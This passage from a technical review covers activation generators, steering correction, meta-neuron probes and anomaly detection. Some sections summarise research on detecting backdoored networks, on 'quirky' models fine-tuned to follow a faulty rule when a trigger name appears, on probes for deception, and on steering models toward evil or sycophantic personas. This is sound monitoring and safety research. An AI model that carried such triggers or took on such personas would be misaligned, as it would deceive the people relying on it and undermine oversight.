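| 0.1 | 37% | 10% | 4% |
| 1 | 97% | 71% | 39% |
| 3 | 100% | 95% | 79% |

The correction keeps most of an edit in directions where real activations vary widely and removes most of it where they hardly vary. Real activations have a more complicated structure, which GLP is supposed to learn, but choosing the noise level t involves the same trade-off. A higher t lets GLP repair more of the damage, but it also erases more of the steering and more of the activation's information about the text.

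The correction slightly damages even unsteered activations, as the reconstruction test on Llama8B showed. It also requires twenty passes through a 3.4-billion-parameter generator for every token corrected, which takes roughly eight times as much computation as one pass through the 8-billion-parameter language model.

### Three steering tests

Luo and colleagues tested the correction on three kinds of steering vector. In each test, they varied the steering strength and scored the resulting text for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept.

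The first test used 500 random features from an SAE trained on Llama8B. Each feature has a written description, based on the text that activates it, and a separate direction for steering. For each feature, the model answered five instructions at ten steering strengths, and a language-model judge compared the answers with the description. The correction improved the trade-off between expressing the concept and writing fluently. SAE steering can fail because a feature's direction doesn't match its description, but the correction doesn't use the descriptions, so it can't fix that mismatch. The improvement therefore suggests that some failures have another cause, such as off-manifold activations.

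The second test used persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, to make the instruction-tuned version of Llama8B evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. For each trait, the model answered 20 questions ten times each. The correction produced stronger traits at the same fluency, even though GLP had trained only on the base version. The published examples of the evil persona have a fluency score of 34 out of 100, so the correction reduced the damage from very strong steering, but the text was still poor.

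In the third test, the researchers steered Llama1B towards positive sentiment on 100 neutral openings, using the difference between average activations on contrasting texts. They repeated this with generators of different sizes at different stages of training. Generators trained with more compute gave better results, and the improvement closely followed the fall in their loss.

The gains appear mainly when the steering vector is at least as long as the average activation. The sentiment test covers only this range, with vectors one to two times the average length.

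Most of the scores come from language-model judges, which may be biased towards certain kinds of text. Luo and colleagues therefore ran a larger sentiment test on Llama8B with 1,000 openings, measuring sentiment with a dedicated classifier and fluency by the probability Llama8B assigned to the text. The correction again improved the trade-off for both positive and negative sentiment. But probability is also an imperfect measure of fluency, because repetitive text can be highly probable.

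### More realistic, or only gentler?

The correction may simply weaken the edit, as it does in the bell-curve example, so better fluency doesn't prove that the corrected activations are realistic. In the published examples with equal fluency, the corrected runs used larger edit strengths than the uncorrected ones (1.6 compared with 1.2 for sentiment, and 3.0 compared with 2.0 for the evil persona).

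Luo and colleagues also ran uncorrected steering at a range of strengths, and no strength gave as good a trade-off as the corrected version. The correction must therefore do more to the activation than weaken the steering.

That change could still be as simple as a change in the activation's length. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the length of a steered activation from its angle to the concept direction, then changed only the length in seven language models. With strong steering, making activations 20% longer than the originals gave lower perplexity than keeping their length the same. Modest increases in length reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8, with little effect on the concept. A single multiplier can therefore greatly improve fluency without any model of real activations.

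*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) uses two other safeguards that take little compute. One restores the activation's original length after steering, and the other limits how far the activation can go in the steering direction. Together they gave a consistent and sizeable benefit.

A fairer test would measure each GLP-corrected activation's length and its position along the concept direction, adjust the uncorrected activations to match on both, and compare the resulting text. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) already measures similar quantities, including movement along the trait direction and the size of the whole change. A second comparison could replace GLP with the bell-curve formula, fitted to the means and covariances of real activations. If GLP still produced more fluent text than both alternatives, the improvement would come from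 the more complicated structure it had learned.

Even then, calling the activations realistic would require a check that doesn't depend on GLP, such as measuring their distance to the nearest real activations from new text.

### Steering proteins up and down

Hinjos and Urcelay tested the correction on the smaller of their two protein models, using their best generator. They steered three properties: hydrophobicity (how strongly a protein repels water), electric charge per amino acid, and an instability index. For each property, the steering vector was the difference between average activations on proteins with high and low values.

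A protein model of this kind fills in hidden amino acids. In each of 30 rounds, Hinjos and Urcelay hid a random 10% of the protein, steered the activations at the hidden positions, and let the model choose new amino acids. In one version of the experiment, they corrected the steered activations before the model chose; in the other, they did not. In both versions they restored each activation's original length after adding the steering vector, so the uncorrected version already had one of the safeguards that take little compute.

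The experiment steered 40 low-scoring proteins up and 40 high-scoring ones down. The separation is the upward effect minus the downward effect, so any shift that is the same for all proteins regardless of steering direction cancels out. The table gives the separation in units of each property's standard deviation among natural proteins. Strength is the length of the added vector relative to the average activation.

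| Property | Strength | Separation without correction | Separation with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrophobicity | 0.128 | 0.25 | 2.12 |
| | 0.257 | 0.17 | 3.46 |
| | 0.642 | 3.07 | 7.41 |
| Charge | 0.128 | −0.02 | 1.54 |
| | 0.257 | 0.92 | 3.60 |
| | 0.642 | 7.17 | 9.34 |
| Instability | 0.128 | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| | 0.257 | 0.34 | 1.59 |
| | 0.642 | 1.08 | 4.13 |

The correction separated the two directions clearly on all three properties, often at strengths where uncorrected steering did almost nothing. This suggests that it did more than soften the edit. The high noise level may explain the result. Hinjos and Urcelay started the correction at t = 0.7, so the mixture contained only 30% of the edited activation. The noise may have erased much of the information about the original protein, leaving less to counteract the steering vector. A control that added the same noise and removed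 it with a simpler method would help to test this.

The correction also biases the output. Even without steering, it made proteins more hydrophobic by about 1.8 standard deviations relative to the uncorrected version, whether they started with low or high hydrophobicity, and it consistently added the amino acids leucine and valine. A generator that moves activations towards typical values also moves the output towards what is typical in its training data.

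### Typical activations, but not typical proteins

Hinjos and Urcelay measured how typical an activation was using the generator's loss, which is lower for activations like those it trained on. For hydrophobicity, the loss was 0.869 on real activations and 1.743 after the strongest steering. One correction lowered it to 0.944, removing over 90% of the increase. This test is partly circular, because they used the same generator to correct the activations and to evaluate the result.

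The improvement disappeared when Hinjos and Urcelay fed the finished sequences back into the protein model. Sequences generated with the correction produced activations no more typical than those from sequences generated without it. According to their explanation, the correction changes activations, but only the choice of amino acids carries over from each round. The model then computes new activations from the new sequence, and these need not resemble the corrected ones.

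The proteins also became less likely to fold into a stable shape. Hinjos and Urcelay measured this with pTM, a predicted score from 0 to 1 for confidence in the folded structure. Their six groups of starting proteins had average scores between 0.37 and 0.65. Thirty rounds of rewriting, with no steering or correction, reduced every group's average to between 0.23 and 0.32. Adding steering or correction made little difference. Hinjos and Urcelay attribute the drop to the amount of rewriting. Each round hides and rewrites a random 10% of a protein, so 30 rounds replace about 96% of its positions at least once. Fold confidence was preserved when they rewrote no more than about 15% of the positions.

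A more careful search that changed at most 50 amino acids preserved more of the structure, with a pTM of 0.41 compared with 0.29 for the usual procedure. But it changed hydrophobicity only about an eighth as much.

In a second experiment, Hinjos and Urcelay tried to produce four structural motifs by fixing an SAE feature for each motif at a high value. They generated 100 short proteins for each setting, with and without the correction.

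- **Helix:** The correction raised the share of amino acids in helices at every setting. Most of the gain came without steering, where the share rose from 54% to 77%. With steering, the correction added only one to six percentage points.
- **Beta strand:** The correction usually reduced the share of amino acids in strands. At the strongest setting, it fell from 11% to 6%.
- **Coiled coil:** The detection rate rose from 6% to 33% at the strongest setting, but the detector was mistaking long single helices for coiled coils.
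- **Zinc finger:** Neither version ever produced a complete motif, although the corrected proteins resembled zinc fingers slightly more.

Hinjos and Urcelay attribute the difference to how far apart the interacting amino acids are in the sequence. Whether a helix forms depends largely on which amino acids are close together, so editing the activation at each position separately can encourage one. The other three motifs need particular amino acids far apart in the sequence to pair up, and separate edits can't coordinate this. The generator can't either, because it corrects each activation independently.

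### UniSteer: moving from one description to another

GLP can correct an edited activation, but the steering vector has to come from elsewhere. Two methods from May 2026 learn where to move the activation based on a written description.

UniSteer, by Shi and colleagues, uses the flow-matching loss with extra inputs. Its generator receives the noisy activation, the time t, a description c, the layer ℓ and the token position i:

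loss = average of ‖predicted velocity(a_t, t, c, ℓ, i) − (activation − noise)‖²

UniSteer edits an activation using a flow that goes from noise at t = 0 to data at t = 1. It runs the flow backwards from t = 1 under a description of the current behaviour, stops partway, then runs it forwards under a description of the desired behaviour. If the two descriptions are the same, the activation returns to about where it started.

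Suppose that, along some direction, activations for neutral answers are centred on 0 and activations for sycophantic answers are centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. With an exact generator, an activation at 0.5 returns at 4.5 if it goes all the way back to noise, and at about 1.67 if it goes only halfway, to t = 0.5. In both cases the activation keeps its offset of 0.5, because this method adds no fresh noise.

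The researchers trained one generator for each of three language models, using about 270,000 texts with descriptions such as "Be helpful". They compared UniSteer with simple mean-difference vectors and three more elaborate steering methods, all fitted to data from the same sources. Persona scores measure the requested trait from 0 to 100. TruthfulQA scores are the percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative. AxBench tests specific concepts on a scale from 0 to 2. RECAST scores are the percentage of answers that satisfy every automatically checkable constraint, with up to 5 or 10 constraints per prompt. Each cell gives UniSteer's score first, then the best score from any other method or the unsteered model.

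| Benchmark | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 72.0 / 67.3 | 77.7 / 54.7 | 81.8 / 80.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 68.0 / 72.5 | 71.4 / 73.9 | 90.8 / 87.7 |
| AxBench | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.74 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.60 |
| RECAST, up to 5 constraints | 14.7 / 14.5 | 12.9 / 13.7 | 21.5 / 21.5 |
| RECAST, up to 10 constraints | 6.8 / 5.8 | 6.6 / 5.2 | 13.1 / 11.5 |

UniSteer performed best on every model for personas and for the larger sets of constraints, although its gains on constraints were small. It used one generator per model for all requests, while most other methods needed a separate fit for each trait or concept. The generator could also classify text by rebuilding an activation under each of two descriptions and choosing the description that gave the smaller error. On a test of toxic language, its accuracy was 80%, 82% and 85% on the three models, compared with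 80%, 77% and 77% for the best alternative.

The persona scores leave out answers with a coherence score of 40 or less, so they don't show how often steering ruined the text. Shi and colleagues also searched separately for each model and benchmark to find a good guidance scale, which controls how much to exaggerate the difference between the generator's predictions with and without the description. The searches covered values from 5 to 70, and scales that large could push an activation well beyond the distribution the generator learned. In the two RECAST tests, every prompt already states the constraints, so the unsteered model's score shows what prompting alone achieves. The comparisons on the other three benchmarks leave out the obvious alternative of putting the description in the prompt.

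### FLAS: learning from the text that follows

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, did make that comparison. Their method, flow-based activation steering (FLAS), starts from the model's current activation h and moves it in N steps:

h_next = h + (T / N) × velocity(h, t, description)

The total time T sets the steering strength. FLAS recalculates the velocity at every step and for every token, taking earlier tokens into account. If the velocity never changed, this would be ordinary steering with a fixed vector.

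Jin and colleagues trained FLAS without the flow-matching loss. They adjusted its velocity network so that the frozen language model gave a high probability to example answers that express a concept. A second loss term penalized the network for using the same direction for every concept. FLAS therefore learns which movements of the activations produce the right text, but nothing in its training requires the resulting activations to be typical.

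FLAS was trained on about 16,000 AxBench concepts. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 2 on concept, instruction following and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The table gives results on concepts absent from training. HyperSteer, the main learned competitor, generates a steering vector from a description.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
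|---|---|---|
| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 |
| Prompting | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.608 | 0.934 |

On the smaller model, FLAS clearly beat prompting, even though GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt specifically for each concept. On the larger model, the lead of 0.022 is too small to mean much. The choice of 100 test concepts alone could move the smaller model's score by about 0.04, and the scores for prompting and HyperSteer come from earlier papers that used a different selection of concepts.

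Jin and colleagues found that the activations followed curved paths and that different tokens moved in quite different directions. With one step instead of three, the score on the smaller model fell from 1.015 to 0.837. They take this as evidence that good steering needs a curved path, but taking three steps also means running the velocity network three times, and the extra computation may contribute to the higher score. Testing a larger network that takes only one step would help separate the two effects.

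FLAS makes text generation 39% to 52% slower, which is modest compared with running GLP 20 times for each token. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues compared their method with GLP's correction. Applying that correction to activations edited by FLAS would show whether those activations had left the normal region, though adding it to a prompting baseline would make little sense.

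## Reading concepts and predicting answers with activation generators

Steering correction uses only the activations that GLP produces. GLP also computes intermediate values, and Luo and colleagues tested whether these are easier to interpret than the language model's activations.

### Reading a meta-neuron

A meta-neuron is a single hidden unit in the generator. Luo and colleagues read meta-neurons as follows:

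1. Run the language model on a text and take the activation at the last token.
2. Mix it with a little noise, usually at t = 0.1, so that the mixture is 90% activation and 10% noise.
3. Run the generator once on the mixture.
4. Record the hidden units in every block and ignore the predicted velocity.

The noise is there because the generator trained on noisy activations, and a perfectly clean one would be an unusual input. Leaving out the adjustment for t, the value of a meta-neuron is

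SiLU(w · z) × (v · z), where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

Here z is the vector entering the block, and w and v are the unit's two sets of weights. If w · z = 2 and v · z = 1.5, the value is 1.76 × 1.5 = 2.64. If w · z = −2 instead, the value is −0.36. An SAE computes each feature from a single weighted sum of the activation, but a meta-neuron in a late block depends on the activation through every earlier block.

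### One-unit probing

If a meta-neuron tracks a concept, its value alone should predict whether the concept is present. Luo and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays baseball or whether one sentence contradicts another. For each task, they did the following:

1. On the training data, average each unit's value over the texts with the concept and over those without it. Shortlist the 512 units with the largest difference.
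2. Fit a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to each shortlisted unit.
3. Choose the unit that scores best on validation data.
4. Report that unit's score on test data.

The last step needs fresh data because the winner among 512 units probably owes part of its validation score to luck.

The metric is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two texts with the concept score 5 and 3, and two without it score 4 and 1, the text with the concept scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

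The table compares meta-neurons with SAE features, the individual numbers in the layer's output, and the hidden units in the language model's own feed-forward part (MLP neurons). The last column gives the score of a probe that uses all available units.

| Model | Kind of unit | Number of units | AUC, best single unit | AUC, all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama1B | SAE features | 16,384 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
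| | Layer output | 2,048 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| | MLP neurons | 8,192 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| | Meta-neurons | 196,608 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Llama8B | SAE features | 131,072 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| | Layer output | 4,096 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| | MLP neurons | 14,336 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| | Meta-neurons | 98,304 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Single meta-neurons score 0.05 higher than the best alternative on both models. The 95% confidence intervals for meta-neurons and MLP neurons overlap slightly, but they include the variation in difficulty between tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would be more precise. The best meta-neurons for Llama1B also score higher than the best raw units in the much larger Llama8B.

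Luo and colleagues searched a million tokens of web text for the passages that most strongly activated some of the winning units. The top three for the baseball unit, which had an AUC of 0.99, were all about baseball. The contradiction unit had an AUC of only 0.74, and its top passages contained disagreements and contrasts, such as a writer rejecting the lesson someone else drew from the Vietnam War. Three passages per unit show what activates it most strongly, but not whether unrelated text also activates it moderately.

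### Does the number of units matter?

Luo and colleagues found no noticeable relationship between the number of units and the score. The SAE for Llama8B has a third more features than GLP has meta-neurons but scores much worse, so GLP's lead over that SAE can't come from having more units.

GLP's lead over MLP neurons is less clear because GLP has 24 times as many units to choose from on Llama1B and about 7 times as many on Llama8B. Scoring the chosen units on test data removes the effect of lucky choices, but a larger and more varied pool is still more likely to contain a unit that tracks the concept. A generator with random, untrained weights would be a good control because it would have just as many units. Another would be to add MLP neurons from several layers of the language model to the comparison.

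Training seems to improve the units. In a separate test with inputs that were half noise, the one-unit scores rose with training compute and showed no sign of levelling off. The number of units is fixed during a training run, so a larger pool can't explain the improvement within a run. However, Luo and colleagues apparently used the last checkpoint to choose the candidate units, which would put earlier checkpoints at a disadvantage.

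The shortlist could also affect the comparison. For the language model's own units, testing every unit gave the same scores as testing only the shortlist of 512. Luo and colleagues don't report this check for SAE features or meta-neurons. For Llama1B, the shortlist covers a quarter of the layer output but only 0.26% of the meta-neurons, so it may well have missed better meta-neurons.

### Concentrated information

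When a simple classifier can use all the units, it does only as well with GLP's meta-neurons as with the raw activations. GLP can't add information about the text, because it computes its meta-neurons from an activation and some noise. It could have made the existing information easier for the classifier to use, but on these tasks it didn't. The language model's activations already carry the concepts, spread over many numbers, and GLP gathers more of each concept into one unit.

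An ordinary probe on the layer output is the better choice for someone who has labelled examples and only wants to detect a concept. It scores 0.94 on Llama8B, compared with 0.87 for the best meta-neuron. Single meta-neurons are more useful for exploring what a network represents, since a person can examine them one at a time. But the experiment used labels to find the right meta-neuron for each concept, so it doesn't show how many of the others have a recognisable meaning.

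### Meta-neurons for proteins

Hinjos and Urcelay tested the idea of concentration more directly on their protein models. They used 110 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database that labels individual amino acids, for example as part of a functional region. For each concept, they took amino acids with and without the label from the same proteins, so a unit couldn't score well just by distinguishing between proteins. They trained the probes on half of the proteins and tested them on the other half.

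| Kind of unit | Average AUC, 8-million-parameter model | Average AUC, 650-million-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-neurons | 0.903 | 0.932 |
| SAE features | 0.845 | 0.872 |
| Feed-forward neurons | 0.877 | 0.850 |
| Residual stream | 0.833 | 0.872 |

The best meta-neuron beat the best SAE feature on 104 of the 110 concepts in the small model and on 105 in the large one. It beat the best feed-forward neuron on 92 concepts in the small model and 109 in the large one. These concept-by-concept results are stronger evidence of a consistent lead than the overlapping intervals in the language-model study.

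The number of candidates also differs greatly here. Hinjos and Urcelay read every meta-neuron at three noise levels, and the probe selects from these readings. For the small model this gives about 92,000 candidates, nine times as many as the SAE has.

They then ran two tests to check whether the winning meta-neurons contained any information the SAE lacked. In the first, they predicted each winning meta-neuron from a weighted sum of all 10,240 SAE features. The median R² was 0.76 for the small model and 0.73 for the large one, so the SAE features explained most of the variance in a typical winning meta-neuron.

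In the second test, Hinjos and Urcelay replaced the single SAE feature with a probe on the 2, 5, 10 or 20 features that best separated the two groups in the training data. With up to 20 features, the probe matched the meta-neuron's AUC on 94 of the 104 concepts in one model and 101 of the 105 in the other. On most of the remaining concepts, it fell only slightly short. Each model had one concept with a larger gap, but the concept differed between models, so they don't conclude that the SAE is unable to represent either one.

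They conclude that the generator mostly concentrates information that the SAE spreads over several features, and adds little new information. The second test favors the SAE because the probe uses labels to learn how to combine 20 features, whereas the generator formed its units without labels. The test is still a fair way to check whether the information is present in the SAE's features.

Meta-neurons were less successful with ten properties of whole proteins, such as molecular weight and hydrophobicity. Hinjos and Urcelay averaged each unit over the protein and measured how well that average ranked proteins by each property. In the small model, the average rank correlation was 0.67 for meta-neurons and 0.60 for SAE features, but in the large model it was 0.56 and 0.57. The advantage therefore seems to depend on the kind of concept, and the 110 labels are mostly of one kind, functional regions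 and sequence patterns.

All of this evidence is correlational, as with any probe. Meta-neurons are also part of the generator, so the network under study never uses them. One could look for a causal effect by holding a meta-neuron at a chosen value while the generator removes noise from an activation, putting the result back into the network, and checking whether the output changes. Hinjos and Urcelay suggest fixing meta-neurons in this way as future work.

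### Predicting an answer's activations from the prompt

GLP models one token at a time, without information about the rest of the text. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) studied how activations in one part of a conversation predict those in a later part. A language model usually chooses each token with some randomness, so one prompt can lead to many different answers. Measuring how often a model does something rare normally requires generating many answers. He and Jiralerspong tried to predict the answers' activations from those the model computes while processing the prompt, before it generates anything.

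Their main experiments use the language model Qwen3.5-9B. They averaged the activations at layer 18 over all the tokens of an answer, which gives one vector of 4,096 numbers per answer. The training data contain 500,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots (LMSYS-Chat-1M), with four answers to each. They compared four predictors:

- a linear formula that takes the activation at the last token of the prompt and predicts the average activation over the possible answers;
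- a feed-forward network (MLP) that makes the same prediction from the whole prompt, which it receives as 32 averages over successive stretches of text;
- a bell curve centred on the MLP's prediction, with a fitted spread to describe how the answers vary;
- a flow-matching generator with 353 million parameters, which takes the same 32 averages and samples possible answer activations.

The table gives the R² for the average answer activation. WeirdChat contains prompts that lead to unexpected AI behaviour, and IFEval contains prompts with instructions that a program can check. Neither was in the training data. The table omits the bell curve because it has the same average as the MLP.

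| Predictor | New LMSYS prompts | WeirdChat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| MLP | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Average of the flow's samples | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The linear formula did best with few training prompts, and the other two overtook it as the data grew. Adding prompts helped more than adding answers to each prompt. With 100,000 prompts, increasing the number of answers per prompt from 2 to 16 raised the MLP's R² only from 0.847 to 0.870.

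These scores are high, but much of an average answer activation probably reflects the topic, language and format of the answer, which the prompt largely determines. In a second experiment that supports this, He and Jiralerspong used the prompt activations of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the answer activations of Qwen3.5-9B. The MLP's R² was 0.81, compared with 0.86 when it used Qwen3.5's own activations and the same number of prompts. For Gemma 4, a model from another developer, the figures were 0.82 and 0.85.

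He and Jiralerspong present this as evidence that forecasts can transfer between models. It also means that most of what they can predict isn't specific to the internal state of the model that will answer. Comparison with a predictor based on an ordinary numerical summary of the prompt's text would show how much of the result requires a language model's activations.

### Predicting how much answers vary

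The flow-matching generator's main advantage should be describing the range of possible answers. He and Jiralerspong tested this with the energy score, a version of the continuous ranked probability score used for the GPT-2 generator that applies to whole vectors. The bell curve was about 1% better on LMSYS prompts, and the flow was 2% to 3% better on the other two prompt sets. Both methods overestimated how much the answers to one prompt vary, by 30% to 96% depending on the method and prompts.

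On LMSYS prompts, the flow did better on three further measures of fit, but the bell curve was better at ranking the prompts by how varied their answers were. For Gemma 4, the bell curve couldn't rank them at all, and the flow ranked them only weakly. A bell curve is therefore a strong baseline for this task, and a generator with hundreds of millions of parameters improves on it only in some respects.

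He and Jiralerspong also tested whether the forecasts could be used to predict unwanted behaviour. They trained probes on activations from real answers to detect behaviour such as deception, then applied them to the predicted activations for 532 new WeirdChat prompts. For comparison, they trained classifiers to predict the behaviour directly from the prompt's activations. Probes on the MLP's forecasts predicted behaviour better than the direct classifiers for all four groups of behaviour, though some gains were small. Averaging over 1,024 samples from the bell curve or the flow did not consistently improve on the MLP's single forecast.

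Both approaches start from the same prompt activations, so the forecasts can't contain extra information about the prompt. The gain more likely comes from the forecaster's training on half a million prompts without behaviour labels, since the labelled training set had only 1,596 prompts. The labels came from another language model, GPT-6 Luna, and were not extensively checked against human judgement.

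### Flagging unusual activations

Luo and colleagues suggest that a high GLP loss could also flag unusual activations. Other researchers have used the loss of image diffusion models to measure how typical an image is, but Luo and colleagues didn't test the idea on activations.

Experience with other generative models suggests caution. A normalizing flow turns data into noise through reversible steps, so it can calculate a probability density for any input. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) discusses a well-known failure in which a flow trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gives a higher density to pictures of house numbers than to photographs of the kind it was trained on. Using low density to detect the house numbers gives an AUC below 0.10, which means that when a house number is paired with a familiar photograph, the house number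 gets the higher density more than 90% of the time.

This can happen even if the flow has learned its training data well. The average log density of familiar data minus that of unfamiliar data is

D(unfamiliar) − D(familiar) + H(unfamiliar) − H(familiar)

D measures how badly the flow fits each kind of data, and H, the entropy, measures how varied the data are. Suppose D is 0 for familiar data, meaning a perfect fit, and 20 for unfamiliar data, while H is 100 for familiar data and 50 for unfamiliar data. The difference is then 20 − 0 + 50 − 100 = −30, so the unfamiliar data get the higher density. Kim and Yoon tested this explanation by adding noise to the house-number pictures, which raises their entropy. A small amount of noise brought the AUC close to 1.

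In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in speech-synthesis models that use continuous normalizing flows, the family that includes flow-matching generators. They propose examining the velocities along the path between noise and data instead of relying on the density alone.

A related difficulty is that ordinary examples usually lie away from the point of highest density. An unfamiliar input closer to that point can therefore get a higher density than a familiar one (*Machine Learning*, 2025, a review of the field).

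GLP's loss is not a density, but it can fail in the same way. Suppose standardised activations have n numbers that follow independent bell curves, and the generator is perfect. The expected loss for an activation x, averaged over the noise and all values of t, is then

(π/4) × (1 + ‖x‖² / n)

For a typical real activation, ‖x‖² / n is close to 1 and the loss is about 1.57. An activation twice as long has a loss of 3.93, so the method would flag it. But a vector of zeros, which represents the average activation, has a loss of only 0.79. The method would rate it as more normal than almost any real activation, although the network may never produce it. Real activations have a more complicated structure, but flagging unusually low losses as well as high ones would still be sensible.

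### Tests on activations

The generator's loss does respond to large artificial changes. In the protein experiments, strong steering roughly doubled the average loss on real activations. This result doesn't show how reliably the loss can be used to identify a single unusual activation, or whether it would rise for an activation that the network produces without steering on an unusual input.

Shi and colleagues also measured the AUC in UniSteer's toxic-language test, which chooses the description with the smaller rebuilding error. It was 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92 on the three language models, compared with 0.89, 0.87 and 0.86 for the best alternative. Comparing two errors for the same activation avoids part of the problem with density, because anything that makes an activation easy to rebuild in general should lower both errors. But someone has to describe the behaviour in advance, so the method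 can't flag a kind of activation that nobody expected.

The score also depends on numerical errors from taking a limited number of steps, so the classifier's accuracy may change with the number of steps. If the flow were exact, using the same description in both directions would return every activation to its starting point, and both errors would be zero.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) ran a test closer to Luo and colleagues' proposal in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They fitted most of their detectors to activations from easy questions with names from the first group. They then tested whether the detectors could pick out prompts with names from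 the second group in a set of harder questions with new names from both groups.

On Llama 3.1 8B, a normalizing flow's density had a lower average AUC across tasks (0.58) than two simpler measures, Mahalanobis distance (0.74) and the local outlier factor (0.76). Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from the average, allowing for how much activations vary in each direction. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the space is around an activation with how crowded it is around that activation's nearest neighbours.

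The flow's output contained useful information even though the flow's density was a poor predictor. When Johnston and colleagues applied Mahalanobis distance to that output, the average AUC rose to 0.74. On addition questions, it rose from 0.48 with the density to 0.99 with the distance.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the density. Johnston and colleagues trained the flow on the original language model, before fine-tuning, but fitted the two simpler measures to the trusted examples from the fine-tuned model. A prompt with Bob's name may be ordinary for the original model. None of their detectors worked well across all models and tasks. A fairer way to test GLP would be to train it and fit Mahalanobis distance on the same activations, then compare how well each detects unusual inputs that were not used to train or fit either one.

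## Whether generated samples can replace real ones for training other tools

Many tools for reading networks need large training sets. A trained generator can produce any number of weights or activations, so researchers might use its samples in place of real ones.

### Tools that read weights

In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (2023), Langosco, Alex and colleagues trained a network to detect backdoors in other networks from their weights alone. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input switches on, such as misclassifying any image that contains a certain pattern. They trained the detector on about 4,000 clean and backdoored CNNs. It was over 99% accurate on triggers like those in its training data and had some success on others.

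Langosco and colleagues have also trained meta-models to turn weights into readable programs, according to Bau Lab's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* estimates that such a tool needs at least tens of thousands of examples, each pairing weights with the correct program. Nobody can write that many descriptions of trained networks by hand, but *Tracr* (2023) provides a compiler that can generate the pairs by converting programs into transformer weights. This requires no training run and the correct program is already known, though compiled weights may look quite unlike trained ones.

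In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to answer written questions about the weights of small transformers. During fine-tuning, they kept training new transformers as examples, about 4,400 in all, with ten kinds of deliberate fault but no backdoors. The language model then detected standard backdoors with an AUC of 0.93 and a mixture of four kinds with 0.81. Real examples were easy to supply because each transformer has only about 2,000 parameters.

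The strongest language models may not need this training. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) discusses a report that GPT-6 Astra can read a small network's raw weights and name the game that network learned to play. It also finds that a model may recognise a familiar training set-up and fill in the rest from prior knowledge. Checking such answers still requires networks whose training history is known.

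### Tools that describe activations in words

Costarelli, Allen and Field (2024), in *Meta-Models*, prompted Llama 3.1 8B to show particular behaviours, recorded its activations, and trained a second language model to answer yes-or-no questions about those activations. The second model detected lying with about 75% accuracy after training only on questions about sentiment. Accuracy fell to about 50% when questions about emotions and languages were added, though each figure averages only two runs. LatentQA allows open-ended questions, and Activation Oracles extend it with more varied training tasks.

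Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, built an oracle that uses activations from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 to answer questions about the image being generated. They ran 500,000 prompts through the generator and recorded its activations. Another model wrote five questions and answers from each prompt and finished image, about 2.5 million pairs in total. After 6 of the 28 generation steps, the oracle answered questions about the final image better than a vision-language model given the unfinished image. It did poorly when the researchers shuffled the activations between questions.

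Each answer in this training set comes from the prompt or image that produced the activation. An activation sampled from GLP was not produced from any text, so nobody knows the right answer to a question about it. Even perfect samples would need labels from another source. An SAE needs no labels, so it could train on the samples directly.

Researchers already use artificial activations to test SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) builds them as sums of known directions, with correlations and hierarchies between features, and its standard version has 16,384 directions. Because the directions are known, researchers can check whether an SAE finds them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that an SAE's true quality can be computed only on synthetic models like this. GLP's samples don't allow this, because their true features are as unknown as those of real activations.

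### The information in a sample

A generator fitted to n networks has seen nothing else of the population they came from. Its samples depend on those n networks, on the assumptions built into its design, and on random noise, which carries no information about the population. For a fixed design, information theory expresses this as the data-processing inequality:

I(population; samples) ≤ I(population; n networks)

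where I measures how much one thing reveals about another.

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the average of some property that has a standard deviation of 1 across networks. With 100 real networks, the estimate has a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1. The researcher then fits a bell curve to the 100 values and draws a million samples from it. Their average is almost exactly the average of the original 100, so the standard error is still 0.1. Treating the samples as a million real networks would give a standard error of 0.001, which is a hundred times too small.

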